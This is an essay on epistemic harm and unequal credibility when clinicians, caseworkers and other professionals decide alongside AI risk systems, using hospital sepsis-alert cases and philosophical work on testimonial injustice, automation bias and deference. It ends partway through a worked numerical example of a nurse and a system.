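# Epistemic harm and unequal trust when people and AI systems decide together

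## Deciding with an AI system: trust, credibility and harm

Hospitals, welfare offices and courts use software that estimates a risk or recommends an action, and a person then decides after seeing the output. Much of the research on such pairings is about how often the joint decision is wrong. Other work, from philosophy, psychology and the study of workplaces, is about how the pairing affects people as knowers, including whose judgement counts, whom others believe, and whether someone can be harmed as a knower even when the decisions are sound. Philosophers call such a harm epistemic because it concerns knowledge.

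Hilke Schellmann described one case in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* in February 2026. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors try to treat early. Following protocol, the charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. When Hart said this, the charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood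 pressure without adding fluid.

The hospital would not discuss the case beyond a general statement that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement, and nobody can know what effect the fluids would have had. The case still illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The patient is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Hart attempted an override, a human decision that goes against the system's output. He also exercised epistemic agency: he gathered and interpreted evidence, reached his own judgement and was ready to answer for it. The charge nurse may have shown automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it or despite evidence against it. The nurse may instead have doubted the alert but followed the protocol anyway, which would look the same to an observer.

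If Hart was right, the physician's arrival prevented a mistake, so the case does not raise the hospital's error rate, the share of decisions that turn out wrong. But Hart still remembered that an objection grounded in clinical reasoning had come across as defiance.

### Four ways to divide a decision

An alert backed by a protocol is one way to divide a decision between a person and a system. Most such divisions fit one of four arrangements, each giving the person less authority than the one before.

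In the mildest form, the AI system gives advice only when asked. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, which Scientific American also describes, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's records, and a doctor who never opens it decides as before. One physician credited it with finding critical information buried in a cancer patient's file.

In the second arrangement, the person decides and the system checks the decision, as when a radiologist reads a scan and software then marks a spot she passed over. She can look again and keep her reading. But whether the person really decides depends on what happens when the two disagree. In *When Trust is Zero Sum*, Malone, Afroogh and colleagues (2024) point out that an employer may call a system a double-check but let a worker's plan go ahead only when the system's output matches it, which they argue makes the worker a subordinate.

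She also works under the third arrangement, in which the human may act only if the human and the AI system agree. *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal story, describes a nurse in a similar position. An alert flagged a patient of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, for sepsis. Beebe was sure the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia, but hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, at some risk of infection and some cost to the patient.

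In the last arrangement, the system decides and a human signs off. The person who signs can then be held responsible, even if they lacked the time or information to disagree. Some systems don't require a human signature. A pilot project in Utah uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions, although physician associations oppose removing human oversight.

Hart's hospital is hard to place on this scale because a ward's written rule and its practice can fall at different points. The hospital says it treats AI output as support for the staff's judgement, which would make the alert a form of advice. But in the emergency department, a protocol turned that advice into an order, and it took a physician to undo it.

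### Trust, reliance, credibility and the last word

When people say they "trust" a system or a colleague, they can mean several different things. Malone and colleagues define trust as a disposition that credits another with competence and truthfulness and promotes reliance. Reliance is acting on advice, whatever one thinks of its source, so it can occur without trust. Beebe, for example, relied on an alert that she did not trust. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues (2025) observe in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine* that behavioural research mainly infers trust from whether participants follow the advice. The difference matters for interpreting this evidence, because that measure would count Beebe as trusting the alert completely.

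Credibility is narrower than trust: it is the degree to which a hearer believes a speaker on the matter at hand. A speaker has a credibility deficit when others believe her less than her reliability warrants, and a credibility excess when they believe her more. Calibrated trust avoids both because it matches how reliable the person or system is, though measuring that match takes some formal apparatus. Decision authority is set by rules and belongs to whichever party's judgement settles the case when the person and the system disagree.

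A person can keep the authority to make decisions but lose credibility and other people's trust. Imagine a caseworker who may override a fraud score on any claim. Each time she does, she has to fill in a form and answer a query from a manager who treats the score as fact. Her colleagues no longer ask for her view of a file. Her decisions still stand, so her formal authority is unchanged, but her manager does not trust her competence, nobody relies on her judgment unless procedure requires it, and what she says about a claimant carries less weight than the score.

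Some nurses describe similar conditions. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports on a poll of 202 nurses that Black Book Research carried out in August 2026. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, 57% had to produce extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 56% said that managers treat AI output as objective even when it lacks context. The sample is small, and the poll recorded perceptions, not observed penalties. Hospitals tend to describe nurses' formal authority. Summa Health in Ohio gives its nurses "final interpretive authority" over AI outputs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AI-savvy is nursing's new edge*. Both accounts can be accurate, because nurses can have the formal authority to override AI and still feel unsafe using it.

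Despite their higher standing, doctors can also lose some of what they need to make a decision. In the setting that Ammeling and colleagues examine, the physician remains the final decision-maker, but a model whose workings she cannot follow weakens her ability to interpret its result and notice a faulty one. She also cannot exchange arguments with a diagnostic model in the same sense as with another physician who disagrees with her, even when the software displays some explanation of its output.

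Researchers quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suspected that some of the health data used by a sepsis model from Epic, which sells medical-records software, encoded clinicians' own suspicion that a patient had sepsis. If they were right, the model's alert partly repeated what the staff already thought, and anyone impressed by it was crediting the software with human judgement. Epic has since released a second version, which it claims performs better.

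### Fricker's two forms of epistemic injustice

The standard analysis of disbelieving people for bad reasons comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. She defines epistemic injustice as a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower, and she distinguishes two basic forms of it.

In *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of her book, Fricker (2007) says that a speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a hearer gives her less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about her social identity. Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, retell Fricker's everyday example of a white police officer who stops a Black driver and asks whether the car is his. The driver truthfully says yes, but the officer does not believe him because of racial prejudice.

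Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires prejudice. She imagines a philosopher who looks up a man on the web, mistakes him for a medic, and so gives little weight to his views on a question in ethics. The man is in fact an ethicist employed in a medical department. Fricker says he has suffered a credibility deficit but no testimonial injustice, even if the web search was hopelessly careless, because nothing ethically bad caused the mistake. A charge nurse who has heard inflated claims about an alert's accuracy, and therefore discounts a bedside objection, seems much like that philosopher. Scientific American notes that later evaluations found Epic's widely adopted sepsis model substantially less accurate than marketed, although Epic cites studies in which the model improved outcomes. The published account gives no sign of prejudice about who Hart was, so on Fricker's definition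 he may have suffered a credibility deficit, but not testimonial injustice.

Credibility excess is more contested. Fricker thinks that being believed too much is usually an advantage and not in itself an injustice to the person believed. Her one exception is a member of a ruling elite whom everyone flatters from childhood until he is too arrogant to learn. Jennifer Lackey argues in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) that excesses as well as deficits can wrong people as knowers. The philosopher Luzzi cites cases from José Medina in which one social group's excess accompanies another's deficit. A sepsis model has no standing as a knower, so believing it too much cannot wrong it. If a machine's excess credibility wrongs anyone, it must be the people who lose credibility by comparison, and whether they do depends partly on the disputed claim that trust is a scarce good.

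Hermeneutical injustice, the second form, arises before anyone speaks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes it as a gap in a society's shared concepts that reflects prejudice built into the social structure and keeps people from understanding or communicating an important part of their experience. Before medicine recognised postnatal depression, a woman who had it could not explain it to her doctor or husband, or understand it herself. Because the injustice is structural, no particular hearer has to be at fault.

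A risk model with no input for what a nurse notices about a patient's skin, or for how the patient walks and answers questions, only partly resembles a case of hermeneutical injustice, because nurses have words for these observations. A missing data field becomes a hermeneutical injustice only if it obscures somebody's experience and does so because some group was excluded from shaping the record.

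### Harm, wrong and injustice

An epistemic harm is a setback to a person as a knower. It can happen by taking away a skill, leaving her disbelieved without good reason, or denying her the use of her own judgement. A doctor who gladly hands routine readings to software, and after some years reads them worse, has suffered an epistemic harm usually called deskilling, though perhaps nobody has wronged her.

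A wrong is a breach of what one person owes another. A manager who promises to consider the staff's objections and then deletes them unread wrongs the staff, even if no harm results. A wrong becomes an injustice when it follows social divisions or unfair structures. Malone and colleagues give the example of a hospital that lets doctors use their own discretion but requires nurses to reach a consensus with an AI system. The hospital might defend the rule if nurses' judgements on the matter really were less reliable, but the nurses have a complaint of injustice if the rule instead reflects the lower standing of a largely female profession.

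The literature does not distinguish these terms consistently. Malone and colleagues use "epistemic harm" for the failure to recognise a worker's agency, which already sounds like a wrong, and call it injustice when identity prejudice explains the failure. Crichton and colleagues define epistemic injustice as a kind of harm. However, empirical research can show that an arrangement leaves people worse off, but it takes a further argument to show that anybody owed them something better.

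Epistemic harm can fall on the workers who decide with the system and on the people they decide about. Patients had trouble being believed well before AI arrived. Crichton and colleagues argue that health professionals learn to rank "hard" evidence, such as blood tests and scans, above what patients tell them, and that psychiatric patients fare worst. As a medical student in Munich, one of them saw a young man on a psychiatric ward who said he was related to the Soviet leader of the day. The consultant took this for a delusion, but it was true. A computed risk score looks like hard evidence, so it could lead professionals to give a patient's own account even less weight, though that is a prediction to test.

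The groups also overlap. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, open with "Susan", a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences. She had asked not to work a night shift but has to work it because she could find nobody with the power to override the AI scheduling system. She is therefore a decision subject when it comes to her own rota. On the same shift, an older patient throws a shoe at the screen of an "AI nurse" after the equipment fails to parse his accented speech. Giving Susan full authority over his care would not by itself ensure that he is heard, so a remedy for one group may do little for the other.

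### When the errors do not rise

If an arrangement makes more mistakes than the one it replaced, that is already a reason to drop it. It is harder to say whether an arrangement that makes the same number of mistakes, or fewer, can still harm someone as a knower.

In at least one case, clinicians have given up some authority to an AI system and outcomes appear to have improved. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically summons a hospital's rapid response team. The automated notifications were associated with more activations and fewer inpatient deaths. This association cannot prove that the alerts prevented deaths, and the software called the team but did not choose the treatment.

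Speed does not always require that trade. The American Medical Association describes TREWS, a sepsis alert that clinicians confirm or dismiss. After adjustment for presentation and severity, the median time to the first antibiotic order was almost two hours shorter for patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than for patients whose alert clinicians dismissed, confirmed later or never addressed. Even after that adjustment, some of the gap may exist because clinicians are quicker both to confirm the alert and to order antibiotics in the clearest cases.

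An error rate does not show how often a person is overruled when she is right. Suppose that a nurse and a system each give a yes or no on 100 patients and disagree on 20, where the system is right 12 times and the nurse 8. Always following the system produces four fewer errors than always following the nurse, but it overrules her eight times when she is right. If someone could have identified those eight cases by listening to her reasons, the rule wastes information, and the complaint against it is partly about accuracy. If nobody could have, the complaint has to rest on epistemic harm alone. Epistemic harm can also lead to more errors over time. In the Black Book poll, 33% of nurses said that they had become less willing to report a near miss, and a ward where near misses stop being reported will probably make more errors later.

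No single kind of evidence can answer the question. Philosophical argument can establish whether overruling a reliable person wrongs her, but not how often it happens. Formal measures can quantify how much less credibility she receives than she deserves, provided her reliability is known. Controlled experiments can isolate how a machine's disagreement affects whom people believe, though often in tasks where little is at stake. Studies of skill before and after the introduction of AI can detect a loss that current error rates don't show, because the system may be compensating for it. Workplace observation shows how a rule operates in practice, usually without a comparison group. Documented cases prove that people have been disbelieved because of a computer's output, but not how often. Trials of remedies come closest to a direct test, since researchers can change who gets a hearing and measure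 the effect on errors.

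## The argument that being trusted less than a machine can wrong a person

Debates about AI at work tend to focus on jobs, and a common remedy is to let workers keep their jobs and work alongside the system. Malone and colleagues think this can leave much of the problem in place. A nurse may keep her job and pay but find that nobody acts on her judgement until a computer's output agrees with it. They argue that this can wrong her, though some steps in their argument are much easier to accept than others.

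### From a scarce good to an injustice

The argument starts from the premise that being trusted is valuable, especially on matters in one's own field. It is valuable partly because people get work and influence through the trust of others. Malone and colleagues also hold that a trustworthy person's sense of dignity suffers when others systematically fail to trust her.

They then claim that trust can be scarce. A good is rivalrous if one person's having it leaves less for others, as with a job that only one applicant can get. Suppose a doctor prescribes one treatment, a program recommends another, and the patient can follow only one recommendation. Malone and colleagues see the doctor and the program as rivals for the patient's trust, which puts the two in what the political philosopher John Rawls called the circumstances of justice, where conflicting claims on something scarce raise the question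 of who should get what. But a program has no claim to a fair share of anything, so any unfairness must be to the doctor.

The same rivalry can arise even when nobody loses their job. If a system performs well, an employer may require workers to consult it, defer to it or agree with it before they act. On Malone and colleagues' account, shrinking a worker's role in this way fails to recognise her as an expert who is trustworthy in her own right. But the three requirements differ a good deal in strength. A duty to agree gives the system a veto, and a duty to defer leaves the worker with no decision to make. A duty to consult takes a few minutes and leaves her free to disagree, which seems no more insulting than asking a surgeon to go through a checklist.

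Malone and colleagues call the loss of recognition an epistemic harm because, in their view, to recognise someone's epistemic agency is to trust her to make decisions and to hold her accountable for them. Someone who is accountable can also take credit when a decision turns out well, and they think much of the meaning and dignity people find in work comes from this. A worker who acts at the discretion of an algorithm may do the same tasks for the same salary but find little meaning or dignity in them.

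In the last step of the argument, the harm becomes an injustice when it results from identity prejudice. In the main example, two patients choose among a male doctor, a female doctor and an AI system, all of them trustworthy enough. Because competence does not settle whom each patient should pick, bias can decide the choice. Malone and colleagues cite research in which patients rated female doctors less favourably than male ones. If patients rank the AI system between the two doctors, the male doctor and the AI system each get a patient and the female doctor gets none.

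Nobody in this example needs to receive worse care, so it shows that a person can be wronged without anyone making an error. It also shows how a machine can make an old prejudice more harmful. If each doctor can see only one patient, the second patient would once have had to see the woman, whatever he thought of her, but now he can choose the AI system instead. The ranking is hypothetical, however, because the research concerned men and women, and Malone and colleagues did not measure where patients would rank an AI system.

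In their other case, a hospital requires its nurses, but not its doctors, to reach a consensus with an AI system. Because this inequality is a standing rule, it applies to a nurse even if every colleague thinks highly of her. Malone and colleagues add that the loss is worse for her than it would be for a surgeon, whose social status as an expert makes up for some of it.

### Why the wrong is meant to be separate from the outcome

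Fricker's account of testimonial injustice explains why this might matter even if the hospital's patients do well. She separates the primary harm of such an injustice from the secondary harms that follow from it, such as a lost job or a wrongful conviction. The primary harm is that the hearer wrongs the speaker in her capacity to know things and pass them on, which Fricker considers essential to human value. This harm occurs as soon as the hearer unjustly refuses to believe the speaker, even if nothing else happens.

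Fricker also describes what the hearer does as a kind of objectification. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) apply this idea to patients. A doctor who relies on a patient's scans and blood tests but ignores what she says about living with the illness treats her as a source of information rather than as someone who informs. Even if the scans were enough for a correct diagnosis, she would still have some reason to object.

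Symons and Alvarado (2022) go further in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, arguing that someone can be better off materially and still suffer an epistemic wrong. Their example comes from the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris*. A teacher assumes that Chris, a Black teenager at a mostly white school, is less capable than his classmates, and gives him extra help. She also applies on his behalf for a scholarship meant for children from single-parent households that rent their homes. When he tells her that he lives with both parents and they own their house, she replies, "Sure you do." He ends up with more of the school's resources than other pupils, but his teacher does not believe him about his own family.

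The example shows that a person can suffer an epistemic wrong without material loss. But the teacher is both prejudiced and mistaken, so the example does not show that an accurate estimate can wrong a person.

Symons and Alvarado link lost credibility to lost dignity through an explicit assumption that a person's dignity consists to a significant extent in the capacity to understand, reason, interpret and experience. If so, treating someone as though she lacked that capacity fails to respect her as a person. A reader who thinks dignity consists in something else, such as having rights that nobody may violate, could accept that the teacher behaved badly without thinking that Chris's dignity was at stake.

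In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished appraisal respect, which is esteem for someone's merits, from recognition respect, which is giving proper weight in one's deliberations to the fact that someone is a person. Low appraisal respect can be deserved, since a poor diagnostician has no right to admiration for her diagnoses, but she is still owed recognition respect. An arrangement could rank a nurse's accuracy correctly and still deny her recognition respect by treating her only as a means of getting tasks done.

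### Deferring against one's own evidence

In the cases so far, other people demote the expert, but she can also demote herself. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which they regard as a kind of negligence, the operator follows the system's cue, or the absence of one, without looking at accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, she has looked at that evidence and follows the system anyway. This involves epistemic deference, which they define as treating another's judgement as more authoritative than one's own simply because of whose judgement it is.

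They give the example of an experienced radiologist whose software classifies a lung nodule as benign. He notices that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, both of which he knows are established warning signs. He concludes that the nodule is probably not benign. But he discharges the patient without follow-up because he believes the software has more authority on the matter than he does.

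Jovchevski and colleagues offer several arguments that this damages his autonomy. On a procedural account of autonomy, a person's action is her own if it comes from beliefs and desires that she formed in the right way and that fit together. The radiologist's action contradicts a belief he could easily bring to mind, so on this account it is not his own. This argument works only for a confident operator. Jovchevski and colleagues admit that if the radiologist were unsure of his reading and had good reason to think the software better, following it would be his own rational choice. For the unsure operator, they turn to a different requirement, the capacity to revise one's beliefs. One wrong output is no reason to give up on a generally reliable system, but someone whose trust does not change after the errors have become a pattern may no longer be exercising that capacity.

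Their remaining argument about autonomy uses a substantive account, on which a person acts autonomously only if she sees herself as a legitimate authority on her own decisions. A workplace can weaken this attitude by demanding a long justification each time she departs from the system's output, or by treating the output as the standard in audits. It may also give her fewer chances to practise the skills on which her confidence depends. This argument is close to that of Malone and colleagues, since the fault lies partly with whoever designed the arrangement.

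Jovchevski and colleagues also object on behalf of the decision subject. Where lives are at stake, a person stays in the loop to consider the reasons in the particular case and answer for the decision. If a patient asks why a doctor ignored two warning signs, the doctor can't adequately answer by saying that the system is usually right. The doctor may be harming her own agency in that situation, but the patient is the one with the grievance.

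To show how often strong automation bias happens, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. The experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance, and in 67 of them adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own independent assessment. The change improved accuracy 29 times and overturned a correct evaluation 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38, about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, as automation bias.

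That count measures error reasonably well but is a poor measure of damage to autonomy, because a pathologist who changes her answer does not know whether the system is right this time. If she switches for the same reasons in two cases, and the system happens to be right in one and wrong in the other, then either both switches compromised her autonomy or neither did. If the harm is supposed to be separate from the outcome, the outcome cannot determine in which cases the harm occurred.

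### If the machine really is better

If a system is more reliable than a nurse, ranking it above her is accurate, so she suffers no credibility deficit.

Symons and Alvarado imagine a university dean deciding whether to make a counter-offer to an art historian whom another university wants to hire. Commercial analytics software calculates that her departure would not affect the university's reputation. The head of her department insists that it would be a serious loss, and the dean goes with the software. Symons and Alvarado accept that if the software really can judge her work better than an unaided human, the department head should defer to it, and nobody has harmed him epistemically.

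Symons and Alvarado reply that the software often isn't better. In their example, the art historian has published four essays in edited volumes or exhibition catalogues, three highly cited articles four years ago and two articles more recently. This is a good record in art history, but software of this kind often misses catalogues, and it may rely on citation counts that matter more in engineering or give no credit for four-year-old papers. Because the method is a trade secret, the department head cannot check whether any of this happened. Symons and Alvarado ask the reader to replace the software with a consultant who knows nothing about art history and uses a checklist and a calculator. Preferring his score to the department head's opinion would be an obvious mistake, and the head could at least dispute his criteria.

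This is persuasive about the dean, but it gives up part of what the argument needed. If the department head has a grievance because the software is worse than he is, a better version might remove it. Elsewhere, Alvarado seems to want more. According to the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, he argues that harm can occur even when nothing goes wrong and the algorithm is better than a human at the task, and he points to the difficulty of knowing how it reaches its answers. The two positions are compatible only if the harm in the second case is something other than the low ranking, such as being unable to question the result.

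A stronger version of the reliability objection comes from philosophical work on authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise have weighed, rather than simply being added to them. Normally, the authority is legitimate because she will act better on the reasons that apply to her by following it than by trying to work things out herself. Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), extended the idea to belief, so that an authority's belief can replace a person's own reasons on the question. This is known as pre-emptive deference.

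Suppose a sepsis alert is much more accurate than a nurse, and she cannot tell when it is wrong. If she follows it only when she agrees with it, she will make mistakes that the alert would have avoided. She would do better to follow it every time, and a rule requiring her to do so would not insult her. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they cannot verify at all or within a reasonable time.

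But neither Raz nor Zagzebski gives a hospital as much support as it might like. Raz allowed that an authority's directives might not bind when they are clearly wrong, and he pointed out that a clear mistake need not be a large one. The answer to a long addition can be off by thousands and no one will notice until they redo it. But if exactly one of the numbers contains a fraction and the answer is a whole number, anyone can see that it is wrong. The dialysis catheter that Adam Hart found is more like the fraction, because he didn't have to be better than the alert at detecting sepsis to see that the fluids could be dangerous.

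Zagzebski's account depends on the person's conscientious judgement that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes. Melissa Beebe, who drew her patient's blood against her own view, had made no such judgement about the alert. She was obeying her employer, who needs some other justification for the rule.

Disagreements are hardest when neither side has made a visible mistake. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, argue that machine learning may make diagnoses more accurate but also more opaque. A clinician who cannot assess how reliable an output is may not know whether to trust it over her own opinion, and they think this uncertainty can undermine her epistemic authority. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, discuss cases of "faultless conflict" between a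 physician and a diagnostic system. They warn that the burden of proof can shift to the physician, and they look for conditions under which she can disagree meaningfully and remain morally responsible.

A shift in the burden of proof can create a deficit even if the system is no better than the physician. If she has to show that the system is wrong before she may act on her own diagnosis, she cannot act on it when the evidence is evenly balanced. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* adds that disagreement is unavoidable in medicine and can be epistemically valuable. That is a good reason to listen to the physician, though again mainly because it helps get more answers right.

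A narrower claim survives the reliability objection. An accurate ranking of reliability can justify letting the system's answer prevail, but it cannot by itself justify ignoring what the other party says. A system that is more accurate on average can be less accurate in the cases where its user objects, and even one that is more accurate in every kind of case may lack facts that the user has. Malone and colleagues mention a nurse who knows what a patient values and whether he can keep to a treatment plan. The AI system makes no calculation error when it leaves this out, but its recommendation is worse as a result.

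### Scarce trust and the claim to be trusted

Trust is often not scarce. People trust several advisers on the same question and can combine conflicting advice into a plan that hedges between them. Malone and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their argument to cases where following one recommendation means rejecting another.

Even that limit may be too generous, because it treats trust and reliance as the same thing. A patient with recommendations from two excellent surgeons can have only one of the operations, so he relies on one surgeon and turns the other down, but he may trust both completely. Likewise, a doctor may lose a patient who chooses the computer's treatment over hers, but it does not follow that he thinks less of her as a doctor. Malone and colleagues say only that the party whose advice is rejected may suffer a kind of dishonour, which may or may not be warranted.

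The argument is stronger if the scarce good is decision authority. When a nurse and a system disagree, only one of them can settle the case, and if a rule always favours the system, she can infer something about what the hospital thinks of her judgement. This narrower version supports the nurse's complaint about a standing rule, but gives little support to the complaint of a surgeon whom one patient turns down.

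One may also doubt that anyone is entitled to be trusted. Trust is an attitude, and people cannot adopt attitudes on demand. A patient who finds his doctor unconvincing doesn't wrong her by seeing someone else, as long as he isn't prejudiced. If she has no claim to his trust, she isn't deprived of anything she was owed when he withholds it or trusts a machine instead.

The best answer is to make the weaker claim that an expert can reasonably demand that people assess her on the evidence and consider her reasons. This demand is closer to recognition respect than to esteem. Malone and colleagues themselves say that recognising workers' epistemic agency does not require blind trust, and that taking their reasons seriously enough to challenge them is a form of recognition. Their proposed remedy, adversarial collaboration, relies on this idea. The AI system looks for weaknesses in the worker's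 case and leaves the decision to her.

Employers probably owe a nurse more than patients do. A hospital hires her as an expert and may discipline her if things go wrong. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for a decision while giving her no real say in it, however accurate the system was. On this view, her claim to a say comes from the job and the responsibility attached to it, and a hospital could meet it by taking away the responsibility as well as the decision. Malone and colleagues would not be satisfied with that, because they think being answerable is part of what makes work meaningful.

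### Prejudice and power

An employer who prefers a system because of its good accuracy figures may have no prejudice, and so commit no testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. Malone and colleagues can agree and still say that the worker is harmed. Symons and Alvarado stretch the concept to cover anyone whose standing as a knower is incorrectly reduced because of a "marginal or subordinate social position", such as that of a department head under a dean.

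The dean may not fit even this wider definition. She may have ignored the department head because he ranked below her. But she may instead have believed a sales pitch about unbiased data, and would have preferred the software to an equal's opinion too. In that case her mistake resembles that of Fricker's philosopher, who misread a web page and took an ethicist for a medic. The department head could still complain that she was negligent, since she owed him a more careful inquiry before setting his expertise aside, but that complaint doesn't depend on his rank.

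Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, uses a broader definition on which any wrong to someone in their capacity as a knower is an epistemic injustice, including isolated incidents unconnected to structural oppression. His example is a person who has washed the dishes and can prove it, but whose housemate dismisses the evidence because she is sure that this person never cleans up. The example shows that the prejudice need not be about race, gender or class, but not that an injustice can happen without prejudice, since the housemate is prejudiced against this person. Much of this dispute is about which cases to call epistemic injustice, and an expert may have suffered a harm, or even a wrong, whichever definition we use.

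Some critics will find it odd to use a concept that came out of thinking about racism and sexism to defend doctors, judges and professors, who have traditionally decided whom to believe. Symons and Alvarado partly accept this objection. They describe a prisoner who was refused parole after a risk assessment whose method was a trade secret, so neither he, his lawyer nor the parole board could inspect it. In their view, everyone involved was arguably harmed as a knower. But they call the prisoner's harm a profound injustice and the officials' harm modest, because the officials took part voluntarily and the decision was not about them.

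Pozzi and Santoni de Sio reply that AI can create new vulnerabilities among people who are otherwise privileged. Their main case is an opioid risk score used in the United States. Doctors can in theory overrule it, but they take some legal and professional risk if they do. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare this with older forms of managerial control, such as the assembly line, and argue that the doctor loses the ability to have her expertise count in medical decisions, which is distinct from losing privacy or freedom as an employee. They also draw on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that each sphere of life has its own standards. If a hospital judges treatment mainly by cost-efficiency, it applies the standards of business to medicine, which they regard as an injustice in itself.

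Formal power can also hide how little discretion a person has left. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. These judges had the authority to ignore the tools but chose not to. It is hard to feel very sorry for them, because they were protecting themselves while defendants bore the consequences of any bad advice the judges followed.

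A better defence of concern for professionals is that the harm can pass through them to other people. In *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, Pozzi (2024) argues that a doctor who sees a risk score may use it to judge whether the patient is credible, whether or not the score is accurate in that case. Unless the doctor feels free to doubt the score and believe the patient, there is nobody in the room the patient can convince.

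### When patients' interests come first

Even if all of these objections fail, an expert's dignity must still be weighed against the interests of the people the decision is about. Avoiding a missed cancer may seem much more important than protecting that dignity.

Malone and colleagues agree. They write that when the question is whether a tumour is cancerous, the most important things are that somebody reaches the right answer and that the patient can make an informed choice. Accuracy can outweigh the epistemic harm in such cases, and they suggest that a more ordinary form of collaboration with the AI system may be appropriate. They think the harm counts for more when little else is at stake. Even if an AI system always chose better dance music than a radio DJ, they would accept slightly worse playlists to let him do his job. They make a similar point about shift schedules, where an algorithm's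 greater efficiency brings the public little benefit and its use deprives staff of a say in their own working lives.

This concession weakens the argument considerably, because most of the cases that make it seem urgent come from hospitals, where accuracy is most likely to take priority. The nurse's complaint still has full force if the system is no more accurate than she is, or if she has information that it lacks, so a sceptic could not fairly say that the argument helps DJs but not nurses. The harm also remains even when something else outweighs it. A hospital may be right to override its nurses for the sake of accuracy and still owe them an explanation and a way to raise objections that does not harm patients.

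Deferring to the system does not serve all of a patient's interests, either. Malone and colleagues say that deferring to an algorithm that knows nothing of a patient's values insults the healthcare worker and injures the patient. The patient may want both the right diagnosis and a doctor who can take account of what the patient says.

### Telling the harm apart from error

An effect of working with AI counts as a wrongful harm distinct from error if it persists when error rates are held equal, it concerns the person's standing or agency as a knower, and the person had a claim to better treatment.

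Applying the condition about errors means comparing two hypothetical arrangements that make equally many mistakes, equally serious and affecting the same people. If the complaint disappears in that comparison, it was about error. The female doctor's complaint in the case without a patient passes easily, because all three options were equally good. The department head's complaint passes only in part. His objection that the software undervalues exhibition catalogues would disappear if the software were as accurate as he is, but his objection that he had no way to question it would remain. Real arrangements rarely match this closely, so applying the condition to them requires measuring, among other things, how often a person is overruled when she is right.

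The condition about standing or agency rules out many ordinary grievances. A radiologist may hate her new software because it is slow, or because the hospital paid for it by cutting her department's budget, but neither complaint concerns her as a knower. Her standing is affected if her colleagues stop asking what she thinks of a scan, and her agency is affected if she stops forming her own opinion because the software's answer comes first.

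A person who has no claim to better treatment may be harmed without being wronged. One example is a doctor who gladly hands over routine readings and loses some skill. Another may be an expert whom a system now outperforms, if her employer has told her honestly why it trusts her less and no longer holds her responsible for the result.

This last condition is the most disputed because people disagree about what a person is owed. They may also disagree about whether error rates are equal, but they agree on what would settle that question, and few deny that being ignored affects a person's standing. Malone and colleagues think that a trustworthy expert has a claim to be treated as one. Symons and Alvarado concede that an expert has no claim to be believed over a system that is superior, and someone who accepts pre-emptive deference could say that the expert should then want to be overruled.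 It is easier to defend experts' claim to be heard than a claim to have their judgment followed, since a hospital can listen to a nurse and still follow the alert. But in an emergency, there may not be time to listen.

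## Measuring the trust people deserve and the trust they get

A rule that favours a machine over people may harm them in ways beyond the mistakes it causes. Whether it does depends partly on measurements, such as how often people were right when the machine's answer overrode theirs, and how much others trusted them compared with how much trust they deserved. Real workplaces usually lack at least one of these figures, so this section begins with an invented case that has them all.

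### A thousand yes-or-no cases

Suppose a nurse and an AI system each judge whether 1,000 patients have a certain infection. The nurse judges 80% of the cases correctly and the system 90%. Their errors are independent, so the nurse is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong than when it is right. Then both are right in 720 cases and both are wrong in 20. They disagree in the other 260, where the system is right 180 times and the nurse 80 times.

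The hospital would make 100 errors if it always followed the system and 200 if it always followed the nurse. The nurse would have avoided 80 of the system's 100 errors and also made the other 20.

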